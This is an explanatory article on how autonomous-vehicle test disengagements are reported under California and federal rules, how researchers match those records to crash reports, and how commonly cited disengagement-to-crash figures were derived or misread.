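# Disengagements and subsequent crashes in public-road tests of autonomous vehicles

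## What a disengagement is and which events must be reported

A disengagement is the end of automated driving during a trip. Developers test autonomous vehicles on public roads, often with a trained person in the driver's seat, and control sometimes passes to that person. Most of these handovers are uneventful, but some happen seconds before a crash, and then it matters whether the human caused the crash, reacted too late to prevent it, or merely happened to be in control. In other cases, the human takes over in time to prevent a crash.

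Most of the public data come from California, which has required companies to report on their tests since 2014, and from a 2021 federal crash-reporting order. The two have different rules about which events companies must report, and this causes a lot of confusion.

### How supervised testing works

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while the system is active. These systems are Levels 3 to 5 on the six-level scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 2 system, found in many ordinary cars, can steer and brake at the same time, but the human must stay fully involved. A prototype supervised by a person can look much like Level 2 from the outside. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, it still counts as an ADS if its maker intends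 the finished product to be one.

The person in the seat is the test driver, also called a safety driver or trained operator. In *Express Terms* (2026), a draft of revised testing rules, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits, expects this person to watch the road, supervise the vehicle and its system, and be able to take over immediately. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) explains that operators at Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, do not navigate, plan the path or steer while the system drives. They monitor the system and prepare to step in if a conflict develops.

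A test driver usually steps in by pressing a pedal or moving the steering wheel. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) describes the same two triggers in remote driving, where a safety driver in the car overrides a human who drives it from a distant control station. In California's tests, the system, a remote operator, or a passenger can also end automated driving.

Drivers take over for many reasons. One is precaution. If a cyclist wobbles beside a parked truck, the driver may take over even though the system would probably leave enough room. Discomfort with a manoeuvre is a weaker motive. Schwall and colleagues described a hypothetical case, involving no danger, in which the vehicle slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk and the operator, seeing that the pedestrian doesn't intend to cross, takes over and resumes speed.

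Sometimes the driver takes over because of what another road user is doing. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) quotes a company's account of a test car that had stopped in a parking lot for a vehicle backing towards it. The operator took over and reversed to make room, but the other driver kept backing up and hit the front of the car. Other disengagements follow technical faults, such as a sensor dropping out or software that stops responding. Either the system detects the fault and hands control back, or the driver notices it first. Some disengagements are planned, because the route has ended or because engineers want to check that the handover works.

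A takeover can have several of these motives at once, so sorting takeovers by motive requires judgement. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) sorts them carefully. It counts 183 disengagements for which the remote driver was responsible over 14,292 km of remote driving in Las Vegas, and excludes those caused by other road users' misbehaviour or by technical failures. California never asked companies to break down their disengagements in this way.

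### The legal definition and Waymo's broader one

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines only two kinds of event as a disengagement when a test driver is aboard. The automated mode must end either "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or because safe operation requires the test driver to disengage it and take immediate manual control. For a driverless vehicle, deactivating the technology counts as a disengagement if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public requires it.

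Under that wording, a detected fault counts whether or not it was dangerous, but a planned switch-off does not. Taking over for the pedestrian who was never going to cross probably does not count either. The wobbling cyclist is a harder case because it is unclear whether safe operation required the takeover or the driver merely preferred it. The company has to decide afterward, and companies have not all decided the same way. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called the figure messy because different teams report different things.

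Waymo uses the word much more broadly, for any event in which automated driving ends, whatever the reason. Schwall and colleagues wrote that only a tiny fraction of these disengagements are related to safety. A Waymo figure and a California figure for the same fleet are therefore not interchangeable. In *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog cited state data showing 174 Waymo disengagements in about 3.35 million test miles for the latest reporting year. That count uses the narrow legal definition, so it doesn't show how often Waymo's test drivers took over in total.

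The department's descriptions of the reporting rule have not always matched the regulation. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which defends the decision to drop disengagement reports, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of the automated mode, including precautionary and routine ones. That is broader than the regulation's text. A company that followed this description would have reported many more events than one that followed the regulation, even if their cars drove the same way.

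### California's two records

Until 2026, companies reported disengagements and crashes on separate forms. The California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020), form OL 311R, was due each 1 January and covered the twelve months to the end of November. It had one row for every disengagement, then listed each vehicle's total disengagements for the year and its automated miles for each month. Form OL 316 covered a single crash. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* required a company to file it within ten days of any collision that arose from the test vehicle's operation on a public road and damaged property or injured or killed someone.

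| | Disengagement report (OL 311R) | Collision report (OL 316) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Yes | Yes |
| Time of day | No | Yes |
| Place | One of six road types | Street address |
| Vehicle | Identification number | Identification number, make, model and year |
| Who ended automated driving | System, test driver, remote operator or passenger | No field |
| Driver in the vehicle | Yes or no | Driver's name and licence |
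| Able to operate without a driver | Yes or no | No field |
| Cause or course of events | Free text | Free text, plus boxes for movement, collision type and contributing factors |
| Weather, light and road surface | Free text at most | Boxes |
| Injuries, damage and witnesses | No field | Yes |
| Driving mode | No field | Autonomous or conventional |
| Miles driven | Per vehicle and month | No field |
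| Link to the other record | No field | No field |

A crash after a disengagement that met the legal definition, the case in the last row, should have produced an entry in both records, but neither form required the company to link the two. Companies did have to report the facts that caused each disengagement, and the regulation listed collisions among the possible facts, so the free text might mention a crash. They did not have to report what happened after the takeover, and the disengagement form has no field for the vehicle's speed or how quickly the driver reacted.

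The collision report also has a box for driving mode, which doesn't distinguish a car whose driver grabbed the wheel half a second before impact from one driven by hand all morning. Both are in conventional mode, meaning that a person in the driver's seat has physical control and the automated system is off. When Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) tabulated the first 26 collision reports in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, they needed to add "manually disengaged" to yes and no as a third answer in the column for autonomous mode.

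That answer can come only from the narrative, which can be short on detail. May Mobility's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2025) describes a test car travelling at about 20 mph through a residential part of Martinez when another car pulled out of a driveway and struck its side. The operator tried to swerve left but could not avoid the collision. If the system had been driving until then, that swerve would ordinarily count as a human takeover, but the account doesn't mention a disengagement or give the time between the operator starting to steer and the impact.

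Both duties applied only to vehicles under testing permits. A company that wants to offer its technology commercially needs a deployment permit, and the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) confirms that companies did not have to report disengagements for operations under those permits. CalMatters' *AB 3061* describes a bill from the 2023–24 session that would have extended reporting to deployment from July 2025, but the exemption was never lifted. The reports also excluded testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation, as well as anything below Level 3. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), the state's collision reports have followed the federal order since 28 April 2026, and other measures have replaced the disengagement report.

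Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in California between December 2024 and November 2025, about double the 4,498,066 that the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reported for the year before. Of those earlier miles, 552,895 were driven with no test driver aboard. No test driver could take over during those miles, so dividing takeovers by all test miles gives a rate that is somewhat too low. The announcement for the latest year gives only the total and doesn't list driverless miles separately.

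### The federal order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The order applies nationwide to both testing and commercial service, with or without a test driver. It covers only crashes, so companies file no federal report when a takeover ends safely, and they don't have to report miles driven.

Its central rule is that a company must report a qualifying crash if the ADS was active at any moment from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. This stops a company from leaving out a crash on the ground that the human had control at impact. At 30 mph a car covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so the window can also include crashes unrelated to the takeover. NHTSA also counts a system as engaged if someone tried to switch it on and the attempt failed, so a few reportable crashes may involve no automated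 driving, and hence no disengagement.

The version now in force took effect on 16 June 2025. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a tow truck removes a vehicle, or any vehicle involved strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The company must include other ADS crashes in a monthly report if it expects property damage above $1,000. Below that amount, it must still report the crash if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object.

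The amendment therefore removed the requirement to report minor crashes in which someone else hits the automated car. The Automotive Service Association's *Federal Government Announces Less Stringent Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) called the relief for low-damage crashes a significant change, and it may greatly reduce the number of crashes reported. Espeland reviewed federal reports from July 2021 to June 2025, almost all of which predate the amendment. In those reports, the other party struck the automated vehicle in 94% of same-direction sideswipes and 95% of backing crashes. It is unknown how many of these crashes did less than $1,000 of damage. Still, a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 would not necessarily mean that the roads had become safer.

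The federal reports show takeovers better than form OL 316 does. They include the system's engagement status, and Espeland could separate crashes in which a safety driver had intentionally disengaged the system from those in which it was simply not engaged. But a company may ask NHTSA to keep parts of the narrative confidential, and any account of the takeover would be in the narrative. NHTSA also warns on its data page that, under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as ADS and vice versa.

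### Four ways a takeover can relate to a crash

A record of a takeover shortly before a crash shows only the order of the two events. Determining how the takeover affected the outcome requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the system had kept driving.

A takeover prevents a crash when the car does not crash but would have if the system had stayed in control. Suppose a test car fails to recognise a mattress on the freeway and the driver steers around it. In California, such an event appeared in the annual report but not in a collision report, and the entry could not prove that the car would have hit the mattress. Estimating whether it would have requires a simulation like those Waymo runs.

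A disengagement comes too late when the crash still happens but an earlier takeover could have avoided it. For example, the system turns left across the path of an oncoming motorcycle, and the test driver brakes only half a second before the two vehicles collide. Braking may well make the crash less severe, but the disengagement still counts as too late because it did not prevent the crash.

A takeover causes a crash if the system would have avoided the crash without it. For example, a driver might mistake a drifting plastic bag for a dog and brake hard, and the van behind might then hit the car. The system had correctly identified the bag and would have kept driving.

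A takeover can also make no difference, when the outcome would have been the same with the system still driving and no earlier takeover would have changed it. Suppose a test driver switches to manual control to return to the depot and stops at a red light. Twenty seconds after the takeover, a distracted motorist hits the car from behind. If the damage exceeds $1,000, the crash must be reported to NHTSA because the system was active within the reporting window, even though the takeover did not contribute to the crash. This category also includes takeovers after which nothing happened and nothing would have happened if the system had kept driving. The cases of the motorcycle, the van and the distracted motorist could all have been reported on form OL 316 with the same box ticked, the one for conventional mode.

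## Matching disengagement records to crash records and counting the overlap

California's disengagement and crash records share no event number, so counting the disengagements that ended in a crash means matching the records by hand. Starting with the crashes makes sense because there are far fewer of them. Favarò and colleagues found 26 collision reports up to March 2017, compared with 5,326 reported disengagements.

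### How a researcher pairs the records

A researcher first reads the narrative on each collision report and keeps the crashes in which the system was driving until a takeover shortly before impact. For each of these, the researcher then searches the same company's disengagement report for the year that includes the crash. The date should narrow that report to a few rows, and the vehicle identification number should narrow those to the rows for one car. The researcher then checks that the road type agrees with the street address on the collision form, and finally that the causes match. For example, if the collision narrative describes a test driver braking for a car that ran a red light, the disengagement row should list the test driver as the initiator and give a similar cause. When exactly one row passes every check, the two records probably describe the same event.

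Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, matched disengagement records to crash records for 2015 to 2019 and found 41 crashes that involved a disengagement. Statistical models that separate disengagements with a crash from those without one, such as Khattak and colleagues', require the same matching.

Disengagement records can be hard to match to a particular crash. On 23 September 2016, the front of another car hit the doors of a Google Lexus after the test driver had taken over. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google's project, which was then becoming Waymo, recorded 123 disengagements for that year, or about ten a month. The paper reproduces one of the company's entries from May 2016, which consists of the month, the word "highway", a note that the reason was safe operation, and the phrase "Disengage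 for a recklessly behaving road user", with no day or vehicle. If the September entries look the same, a researcher has about ten candidates and only the road type and a stock phrase to choose between them.

Banerjee and colleagues seem to have met this problem. They give two possible causes, from the disengagement report, for a Mountain View crash in which a test driver took over near a crossing pedestrian: a reckless road user or an incorrect prediction of behaviour. They don't decide between the two.

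### Where the match fails

Some of these difficulties date from the early years. Before the state updated its form in 2017, companies reported disengagements in any format they chose, and the current columns for date and vehicle came later. The department also blacked out registration or identification numbers on some collision reports, which prevented Banerjee and colleagues from calculating crash rates for individual cars and would also prevent matching those reports to disengagements by vehicle.

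Copying errors also make matching harder. Favarò and colleagues list a Nissan crash under 10 May 2016. The dataset accompanying *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* (Sinha, Chand and colleagues, 2021) lists what appears to be the same crash under 5 October 2016. Somebody has evidently swapped the day and the month. A researcher using the wrong date will search the wrong part of the disengagement report and find either nothing or the wrong event.

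The free-text causes are of limited help in matching records because their wording repeats. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, counted only 304 distinct descriptions among the 6,562 disengagements reported for 2023. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) counted 312 among 6,584 for the same year. Companies give their drivers prompts for writing these descriptions. One template that Ward reproduces gives the root cause as "object, lane detection or other issue", which would fit many events. Apple reported 3,194 disengagements for 2023, nearly nine a day, so company, date and cause could easily leave several candidates, and matching has to rely mainly on the vehicle number.

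Even a precise description may not identify the fault behind the event. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes this point about the California data in general, and adds that the vehicle's logs could reveal the fault.

A match on company, date and car also doesn't show whether the disengagement came before or after the crash. Test drivers sometimes take over after another car has hit them, and Favarò and colleagues put such cases in a separate category. In one example from Banerjee and colleagues, a test car was driving itself when another car hit it from behind. They pair this crash with a disengagement entry about a reckless road user, but that entry may well record what the driver did after the impact, and only the collision narrative can show whether it does.

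Collision and disengagement reports also have different deadlines. If a test car crashed on 3 December 2018, just after a takeover, the company had to report the collision that month but didn't have to report the takeover until 1 January 2020, because it fell just inside a new reporting year for disengagements. Files downloaded on the same day will therefore include recent crashes with no matching disengagement entries, and this gap can be more than a year long.

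Finally, Song and colleagues found that some takeovers in the collision reports were missing from the disengagement reports, so they took the causes of those takeovers from the collision narratives. A company may have decided that the takeover fell outside the legal definition of a disengagement, or someone may simply have left it out.

Waymo's method of deciding which disengagements to report could also produce such gaps. According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo simulates what would have happened without the takeover and leaves out the disengagement if nothing bad would have followed. If a test driver took over, braked needlessly for a plastic bag and was hit from behind, a strict use of this filter would drop the takeover from the disengagement report. It is unknown whether Waymo ever left out such a case, but if it did, the missing entries would include takeovers that caused crashes.

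For these reasons, the collision narrative is the better evidence that a takeover preceded a crash. The matching disengagement record, if there is one, mainly adds a cause and identifies who started the disengagement.

### The open dataset of Sinha and colleagues

Much of this work is clerical. Some companies filed handwritten forms, which the state released as scans. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) describes converting the disengagement file for the year ending in November 2018 by hand because the state published it only as a PDF.

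Sinha and colleagues spent more than three months converting the reports into spreadsheets that anyone can use. The spreadsheets cover disengagements from 2014 to 2019 and 259 crashes up to 10 March 2020. Two members of the group extracted the data independently. Fewer than 2% of the entries conflicted, and the whole group resolved those.

The disengagement spreadsheets give the miles driven and the number of manual and automatic disengagements for each company and month. They also list individual disengagements where companies supplied them, with the reason and sometimes the driver's reaction time. The group added details missing from the crash forms. They used Google Maps to find coordinates and check for traffic lights or roadside parking, and worked out the other vehicle's size from its model. They also included road networks and land use for the two main testing areas, around San Francisco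 and San Jose.

Users can follow one company's disengagements over several years, map the crashes, or test whether roadside parking is associated with more severe crashes. The dataset also makes the first stage of matching much quicker, because users can filter both files by company and date without retyping anything.

Sinha and colleagues' paper keeps crashes and disengagements in separate files and describes no link between them. Its crash variables record the driving mode only as autonomous or conventional, as the state's form does, so they don't show which conventional crashes involved a disengagement. Song and colleagues read the narratives in 233 collision reports and found that the system was still driving at impact in 127, or 55%, close to the 54% that Sinha and colleagues coded as autonomous. Of the other 106 crashes, 41 involved a disengagement, and in 65 the car wasn't in automatic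 mode beforehand. If the conventional crashes in Sinha and colleagues' spreadsheet divide similarly, about four in ten involved a disengagement, but a user would have to read the original narratives to find out which.

The dates also need care, because the crash file runs to March 2020, while the state's disengagement reports for 2019 stop at the end of November. Sinha and colleagues also mention that the reports contain no information about test drivers or near misses.

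### Two shares and a ratio

Dividing the number of crashes that followed a disengagement by the total number of disengagements gives the chance that a reported disengagement ends in a crash. Dividing the same number by the total number of crashes gives the share of crashes that had a disengagement beforehand. This share must be much larger because there are far more disengagements than crashes.

A third calculation divides all crashes by all disengagements. It requires no matching, but it includes crashes in which either the system or a person was driving throughout. The result equals the share of disengagements followed by a crash only if every crash came after a disengagement.

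In a 2017 table of 26 crashes, Favarò and colleagues marked six as involving a manual disengagement. They found no crash in which the autonomous system had disengaged by itself.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disengagements followed by a crash | 6 ÷ 5,326 | 0.11%, or 1 in 888 |
| Share of crashes preceded by a disengagement | 6 ÷ 26 | 23% |
| All crashes per disengagement | 26 ÷ 5,326 | 0.49%, or 1 in 205 |

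In the same fleet over the same years, almost no disengagements ended in a crash, but nearly a quarter of crashes followed a disengagement. Neither figure shows that the takeover affected the crash.

The 23% is also rather uncertain. With only 26 crashes, one more or fewer in the first group moves the figure by about four percentage points, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 11% to 42%. The figure also depends on which crashes are in the denominator, which should be checked before comparing two such percentages. A person was driving in four of the 26 crashes, and without those the share rises to 6 in 22, or 27%. Song and colleagues' 41 crashes make up 24% of the 168 in which the system had been driving, but only 18% of all 233 reports.

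Federal crash reports can help measure the share of crashes that followed a disengagement, but not the share of disengagements followed by a crash, because they leave out safe takeovers and so give no total number of disengagements. For *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) had 1,493 crashes from within the federal order's 30-second window, far more than anyone has had from California. Crashes of driverless vehicles have to be excluded from the total before the share is calculated.

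### Where 0.8% and 1 in 178 come from

According to an early estimate that still circulates, 0.8% of disengagements lead to a crash and 23% of crashes involve a disengagement. Song and colleagues' literature review attributes these figures to Banerjee and colleagues.

Banerjee and colleagues counted 42 crashes and 5,328 disengagements, and the 0.8% is the ratio of these totals. The body of their paper correctly describes this as one accident for every 127 disengagements. But the introduction says that 42 of the disengagements led to accidents, which would mean that every crash resulted from a disengagement. Collision reports contradict this, since the system was still driving in 16 of the 26 crashes in the table by Favarò and colleagues.

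The 23% may come from the table by Favarò and colleagues, which has exactly that share. It does not appear in Banerjee and colleagues' paper. If it held for their 42 crashes, about ten would have followed a disengagement. That is 0.2% of the 5,328 disengagements, a quarter of the usual figure. The direct count, six in 5,326, is even lower.

The count of 42 has another problem. Banerjee and colleagues give their study period as September 2014 to November 2016, yet they count 14 crashes for GM Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. Favarò and colleagues list only two, though their list runs four months longer. Banerjee and colleagues probably included collision reports from well into 2017, when the matching disengagement reports didn't yet exist. This is the same deadline problem as before, and here it inflates the ratio. If both sets of records stop at the end of November 2016, the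 table by Favarò and colleagues has 24 crashes, five of them after a disengagement. On that count, 21% of crashes followed a disengagement, and 0.09% of disengagements, or about 1 in 1,070, were followed by a crash.

The other figure, one crash per 178 disengagements, comes from *Autonomous vehicles’ disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018). It also appears to be total disengagements divided by total crashes. Ward describes the data as running up to January 2017, which would mean the same 5,300 or so disengagements, and dividing 5,328 by 178 gives almost exactly 30 crashes. These can't all have been crashes after disengagements, because companies had reported only 26 crashes of any kind by March 2017. But 30 could be the total number of crashes if the 2018 paper included a few later collision reports.

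Later papers tend to blur the distinction between the ratio of total crashes to total disengagements and the share of disengagements that led to crashes. Song and colleagues repeat both figures as disengagements that led to crashes, even though their own matching shows that most crashes involved no disengagement. Ward cites 1 in 178 as evidence that disengagements rarely lead to accidents. That conclusion is right, but the share of disengagements that led to crashes would have supported it better. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) uses the same number to support nearly the opposite claim, that many accidents are related to disengagement. The ratio can't support that claim, because it would be the same if no crash had ever followed a disengagement.

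Automotive IQ's *How much testing will prove automated cars are safe?* makes the opposite error, stating that none of the 2,578 disengagements in 2016 resulted in an accident. This is wrong if it means that no crash followed a disengagement, because the table by Favarò and colleagues lists three crashes after a manual disengagement in that reporting year, on 8 January, 14 September and 23 September. It could be true if "resulted in" means "caused", though nobody had shown that.

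The totals are also somewhat uncertain. Harris's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, an article about that year's reports, also uses the figure of 2,578, while Banerjee and colleagues give 2,432 for the same year. The difference of 146 hardly affects a rate this low, but the choice of numerator changes it by a factor of four or more.

### How reporting thresholds move the figures

Even if every record were matched correctly, the share of disengagements followed by a crash would be hard to interpret, because companies differ so much in what they report. In Banerjee and colleagues' totals, Mercedes-Benz and Bosch together reported 3,427 of the 5,328 disengagements (64%) while driving about 4,300 of the 1.1 million miles (0.4%), and neither reported a crash. Excluding those two companies changes the ratio of crashes to disengagements from 1 in 127 to 1 in 45.

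Some of that gap may reflect less mature systems, and some reflects what the companies were doing. Bosch labelled all its disengagements as planned tests, though Banerjee and colleagues believed that only the tests were planned and the disengagements occurred naturally. If Bosch had left them out as planned switch-offs, the pooled figure would have looked much worse for the industry.

Waymo had the lowest rate of disengagements per mile among the companies that Banerjee and colleagues compared, but it had one crash for every 18 disengagements, while Delphi, a car-parts maker, had one for every 572. This ratio depends partly on what each company reports. A company that reports only the takeovers it considers necessary for safety will list fewer and more serious events than one that reports every precaution, since most precautionary takeovers are harmless. Waymo also drove far more miles between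 disengagements, which gave other motorists far more opportunity to run into its cars while the system was still driving, and the ratio includes those crashes. The figures therefore don't show that a Waymo takeover was 30 times as dangerous as a Delphi one.

The same thing later happened on a larger scale. Companies reported 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes from September 2014 to November 2018, according to totals that Khan and colleagues quote from an earlier study. That is one crash for every 1,289 disengagements, a much lower rate than the earlier figure of 1 in 127. But two testers accounted for about 147,000 of the disengagements. Excluding their disengagements while keeping all the crashes gives a ratio of about 1 in 100.

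The share of crashes preceded by a disengagement doesn't depend on how many disengagements a company reports, provided the researcher identifies the takeovers from the collision narratives. It does depend on reporting if the researcher counts only takeovers that also appear in the disengagement file. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 takeovers and ten crashes, two of them just after a takeover. If the company reports every takeover, 0.2% of reported disengagements were followed by a crash, and 20% of crashes were preceded by a disengagement. If it reports only the 50 takeovers it considers necessary for safety, and these include only one of the two that preceded a crash, the first share rises to 2% (1 in 50) and the second falls to 10% (1 in 10).

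The second share, the percentage of crashes preceded by a takeover, depends on which crashes must be reported. If takeovers are more or less common before minor crashes than before serious ones, a change to the reporting rule for minor crashes will change the percentage. The federal rule for minor crashes changed in June 2025.

### Comparing causes without linking events

In the Department of Transportation study, Khan and colleagues plan to classify the causes of disengagements and the causes of crashes, then look for correspondences between the two instead of matching records. Their 2024 paper covers only disengagements. They plan to cover crashes in later papers, using both the California and the federal reports.

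They used the reports for 2022 and 2023, which covered 14,778 disengagements. Human drivers initiated 86% of these. They read each distinct description, categorised it by which function of the driving system had fallen short, and counted how many reports used it. Among disengagements with a known cause, 24% were attributed to prediction (forecasting what other road users will do), 21% to planning, 17% to perception, 17% to hardware, software and other system faults, 11% to control, and 9% to localisation (estimating the car's own position). Only about 1% were attributed to factors outside the driving system, such as another driver's illegal manoeuvre.

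The study also tested whether a language model could sort the reports. Given similar examples from 2022, the best version matched the human-assigned category for 95% of the 2023 reports, but for only 78% when counting each distinct description once. The first score is higher because companies often repeat stock phrases, which are easy to classify.

These percentages changed considerably between 2022 and 2023. Planning fell from 30% of reports to 9%, and prediction rose from 19% to 30%. Apple filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023, and the share of its disengagements that it attributed to prediction rose from 25% to 60%. The researchers noticed that companies' prompts had changed between the two years, so part of the shift may reflect different wording rather than changes in the cars. They also describe their categories as shortcomings in how the system functioned, not as root causes,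 because the descriptions contain too little detail to identify root causes.

If the crash half of the study found that planning errors account for 40% of crashes, compared with 21% of disengagements, the difference would be worth investigating, but the comparison couldn't explain it. Planning errors might give test drivers less time to react than failed sensors do, so more of them end in crashes. Companies might also under-report disengagements caused by planning errors, or the crashes might come from companies whose systems plan badly. Nor could the comparison show whether a driver had taken over before any of the crashes, because the features that Khan and colleagues propose to compare, such as road location, weather, traffic signals and manufacturer, don't identify individual events.

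Disengagement and collision reports may also give different causes for the same event. In the collision reports up to March 2017, Favarò and colleagues judged the automated vehicle not at fault in 22 of 26 crashes, mostly attributing the crash to another vehicle's manoeuvre. In the disengagement reports for 2022 and 2023, other road users are rarely listed as a cause. The years are far apart, but the forms probably explain part of the contrast. When a car cuts in without signalling and the test driver brakes, the company may enter an incorrect prediction as the cause in its disengagement report. If the cars touch, the collision report will probably attribute the same event to the other driver.

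## What crash reports say happened between takeover and impact

California's disengagement form has no space for what happened after the takeover, so the main public evidence on the moments between a takeover and a crash is the narratives in collision reports. These usually describe, in order, what the test car was doing, what another road user did, when the test driver took over and who hit whom. Song and colleagues have analyzed them in the most detail, for the 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the system had been driving beforehand.

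### Turning a narrative into a sequence

One researcher read each narrative and wrote down every event as a short phrase, then replaced the phrases with labels. Similar events share a label, such as running a red light and running a stop sign. The number in a label shows who acted: 1 for the test car, 2 for the road user that collided with it, and 3 for anyone else involved. The 168 narratives contained 497 events under 35 labels, about three events per crash.

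*Crash Themes in Automated Vehicles* (Alambeigi, McDonald and Tankasala, 2020) reproduces most of the narrative for the crash of 14 September 2016. A test car was driving itself and finishing a lane change from the far right lane to the middle one when a car in the far left lane cut in ahead of it. The test driver took over and quickly merged back to the right, where a vehicle coming up from behind hit the test car's rear side. Only one of the 168 sequences, ML1-MR3-DG-MR1-X21, fits this account. The test car merges left (ML1), a third vehicle merges right (MR3), the system disengages (DG), the test car merges right (MR1), and the second vehicle hits it (X21).

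The sequence shows that the driver's swerve put the car in the path of the vehicle that hit it, but not whether the system would have braked in time for the car that cut in. If it would have, the takeover caused the crash; otherwise, the driver avoided one crash but had another, possibly milder one.

To find out which events tend to follow each other, Song and colleagues calculated a transition probability for every pair of labels:

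p(AB) = n(AB) / n(A)

Here n(A) is the number of times event A appears in all the sequences, and n(AB) is the number of times event B comes directly after it. For example, a third vehicle merging right appears six times, and a disengagement comes next in three of those cases, including the 2016 crash, so the transition probability is 3/6, or 50%.

Many of these percentages are based on very few events. According to the same calculation, a disengagement follows 100% of the time when the second road user slows down, but the dataset contains only one such slowdown. The method also accounts for only the immediately preceding event, so the percentages for what follows a lane change are the same whatever came before it.

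### What followed the 41 disengagements

A disengagement appears in 41 of the 168 sequences (24%). In 28 of those 41 (68%), the next event was the collision. Song and colleagues list every sequence, so the other 13 can also be divided up.

| Next event after the disengagement | Crashes | Share of the 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the test car | 21 | 51% |
| The test car hit another road user | 4 | 10% |
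| The test car hit an object | 3 | 7% |
| The test car first made another move | 7 | 17% |
| Another road user first made another move | 6 | 15% |

The 68% is the share of the 41 disengagements in Song and colleagues' sample that led to a collision with no other event in between. It doesn't measure the risk that a takeover ends in a crash, because the sample includes only takeovers that did. Suppose test drivers take over 10,000 times and ten of those takeovers end in a crash, seven of them with no other event in between. The transition probability from disengagement to collision is then 70%, while the risk of a crash after a takeover is 0.1%. Another 10,000 takeovers without a crash would halve that risk but leave the 70% unchanged.

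Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, misread the figure in another way. They cite it as showing that 68% of disengagements occurred in situations that would have led to an imminent collision without the disengagement. Song and colleagues didn't estimate what the system would have done, and none of the takeovers in their sample prevented the crash, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many crashes takeovers prevent.

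Song and colleagues think most of these disengagements left the driver too little time to do anything else. This is plausible, but the sequences contain no times. A driver who touched the brake half a second before impact and one who drove on for ten seconds would get the same code if the narrative mentioned nothing in between. The label for a disengagement also doesn't record what the driver did with the controls. Two sequences list the test car's slowing as a separate event after the disengagement, but drivers in other crashes may have braked just as hard without the company reporting it.

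In 22 of the 41 crashes, the last event before the disengagement was something the test car did, most often slowing down (14 crashes). In 16, it was another road user's move, such as merging or passing. Song and colleagues suggest that drivers may have taken over after the test car's own moves because those moves made them uncomfortable. That may be true of some, but in five of the 14 cases of slowing, the test car slowed after it detected another road user, or after another vehicle cut in or ran a light or stop sign. In those cases, the driver and the system may have been reacting to the same danger.

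In the remaining three crashes, the sequence begins with the disengagement. In two of them, the only later event is the test car hitting an object. The record contains no reason for the takeover, so these are perhaps the most likely cases in the dataset of a takeover causing a crash. However, a car that was already drifting towards a kerb would get the same code if the narrative left out the drift.

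### Why the drivers took over

Song and colleagues attributed 19 of the 41 disengagements (46%) to precaution by the test driver and 16 (39%) to a reckless road user. They attributed three others to unwanted movements of the test car and one to an error by the test driver, and classed two as planned. They attributed none of the 41 to a perception, hardware or software problem.

The causes of disengagements in general look very different. Khan and colleagues summarise an earlier study that classified 5,731 of the disengagements reported between September 2014 and November 2018 and attributed 35% to planning, 26% to software and hardware, 21% to perception and 7% to control. The environment and other road users together accounted for only 12%, whereas reckless road users alone accounted for more than three times that share in Song and colleagues' crashes.

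One explanation is that takeovers prompted by other road users leave less time to avoid a crash than takeovers prompted by faults, and so end in crashes more often. A driver can usually take over without trouble when a sensor fails on a quiet road, but a car that cuts in may leave almost no room, whether the person or the system is driving.

Differences in labelling probably account for part of the contrast too. "Operator precaution" describes the driver's motive, while "planning" and "perception" describe the system's errors, and one takeover can involve both. Khan and colleagues note that companies told their test drivers to disengage if they had any doubt, so many disengagements under planning or perception must also have been precautionary. If a driver takes over because the car seems slow to detect a cyclist, one company may record a perception issue and another a precaution. The absence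 of system faults among the 41 crashes is therefore weaker evidence than the large number of reckless road users. Even that number may be somewhat too high, because Song and colleagues took some causes from collision narratives, which tend to focus on what the other driver did.

The reports also don't show how many of the 41 disengagements the system started. For some of the 16 that involved a reckless road user, Song and colleagues couldn't tell whether the driver or the system had ended automated driving. A baseline for comparison is also hard to find, because Khan and colleagues say humans initiated 75% of the disengagements in the earlier study, while Song and colleagues say 25%. One of them has probably reversed the figures.

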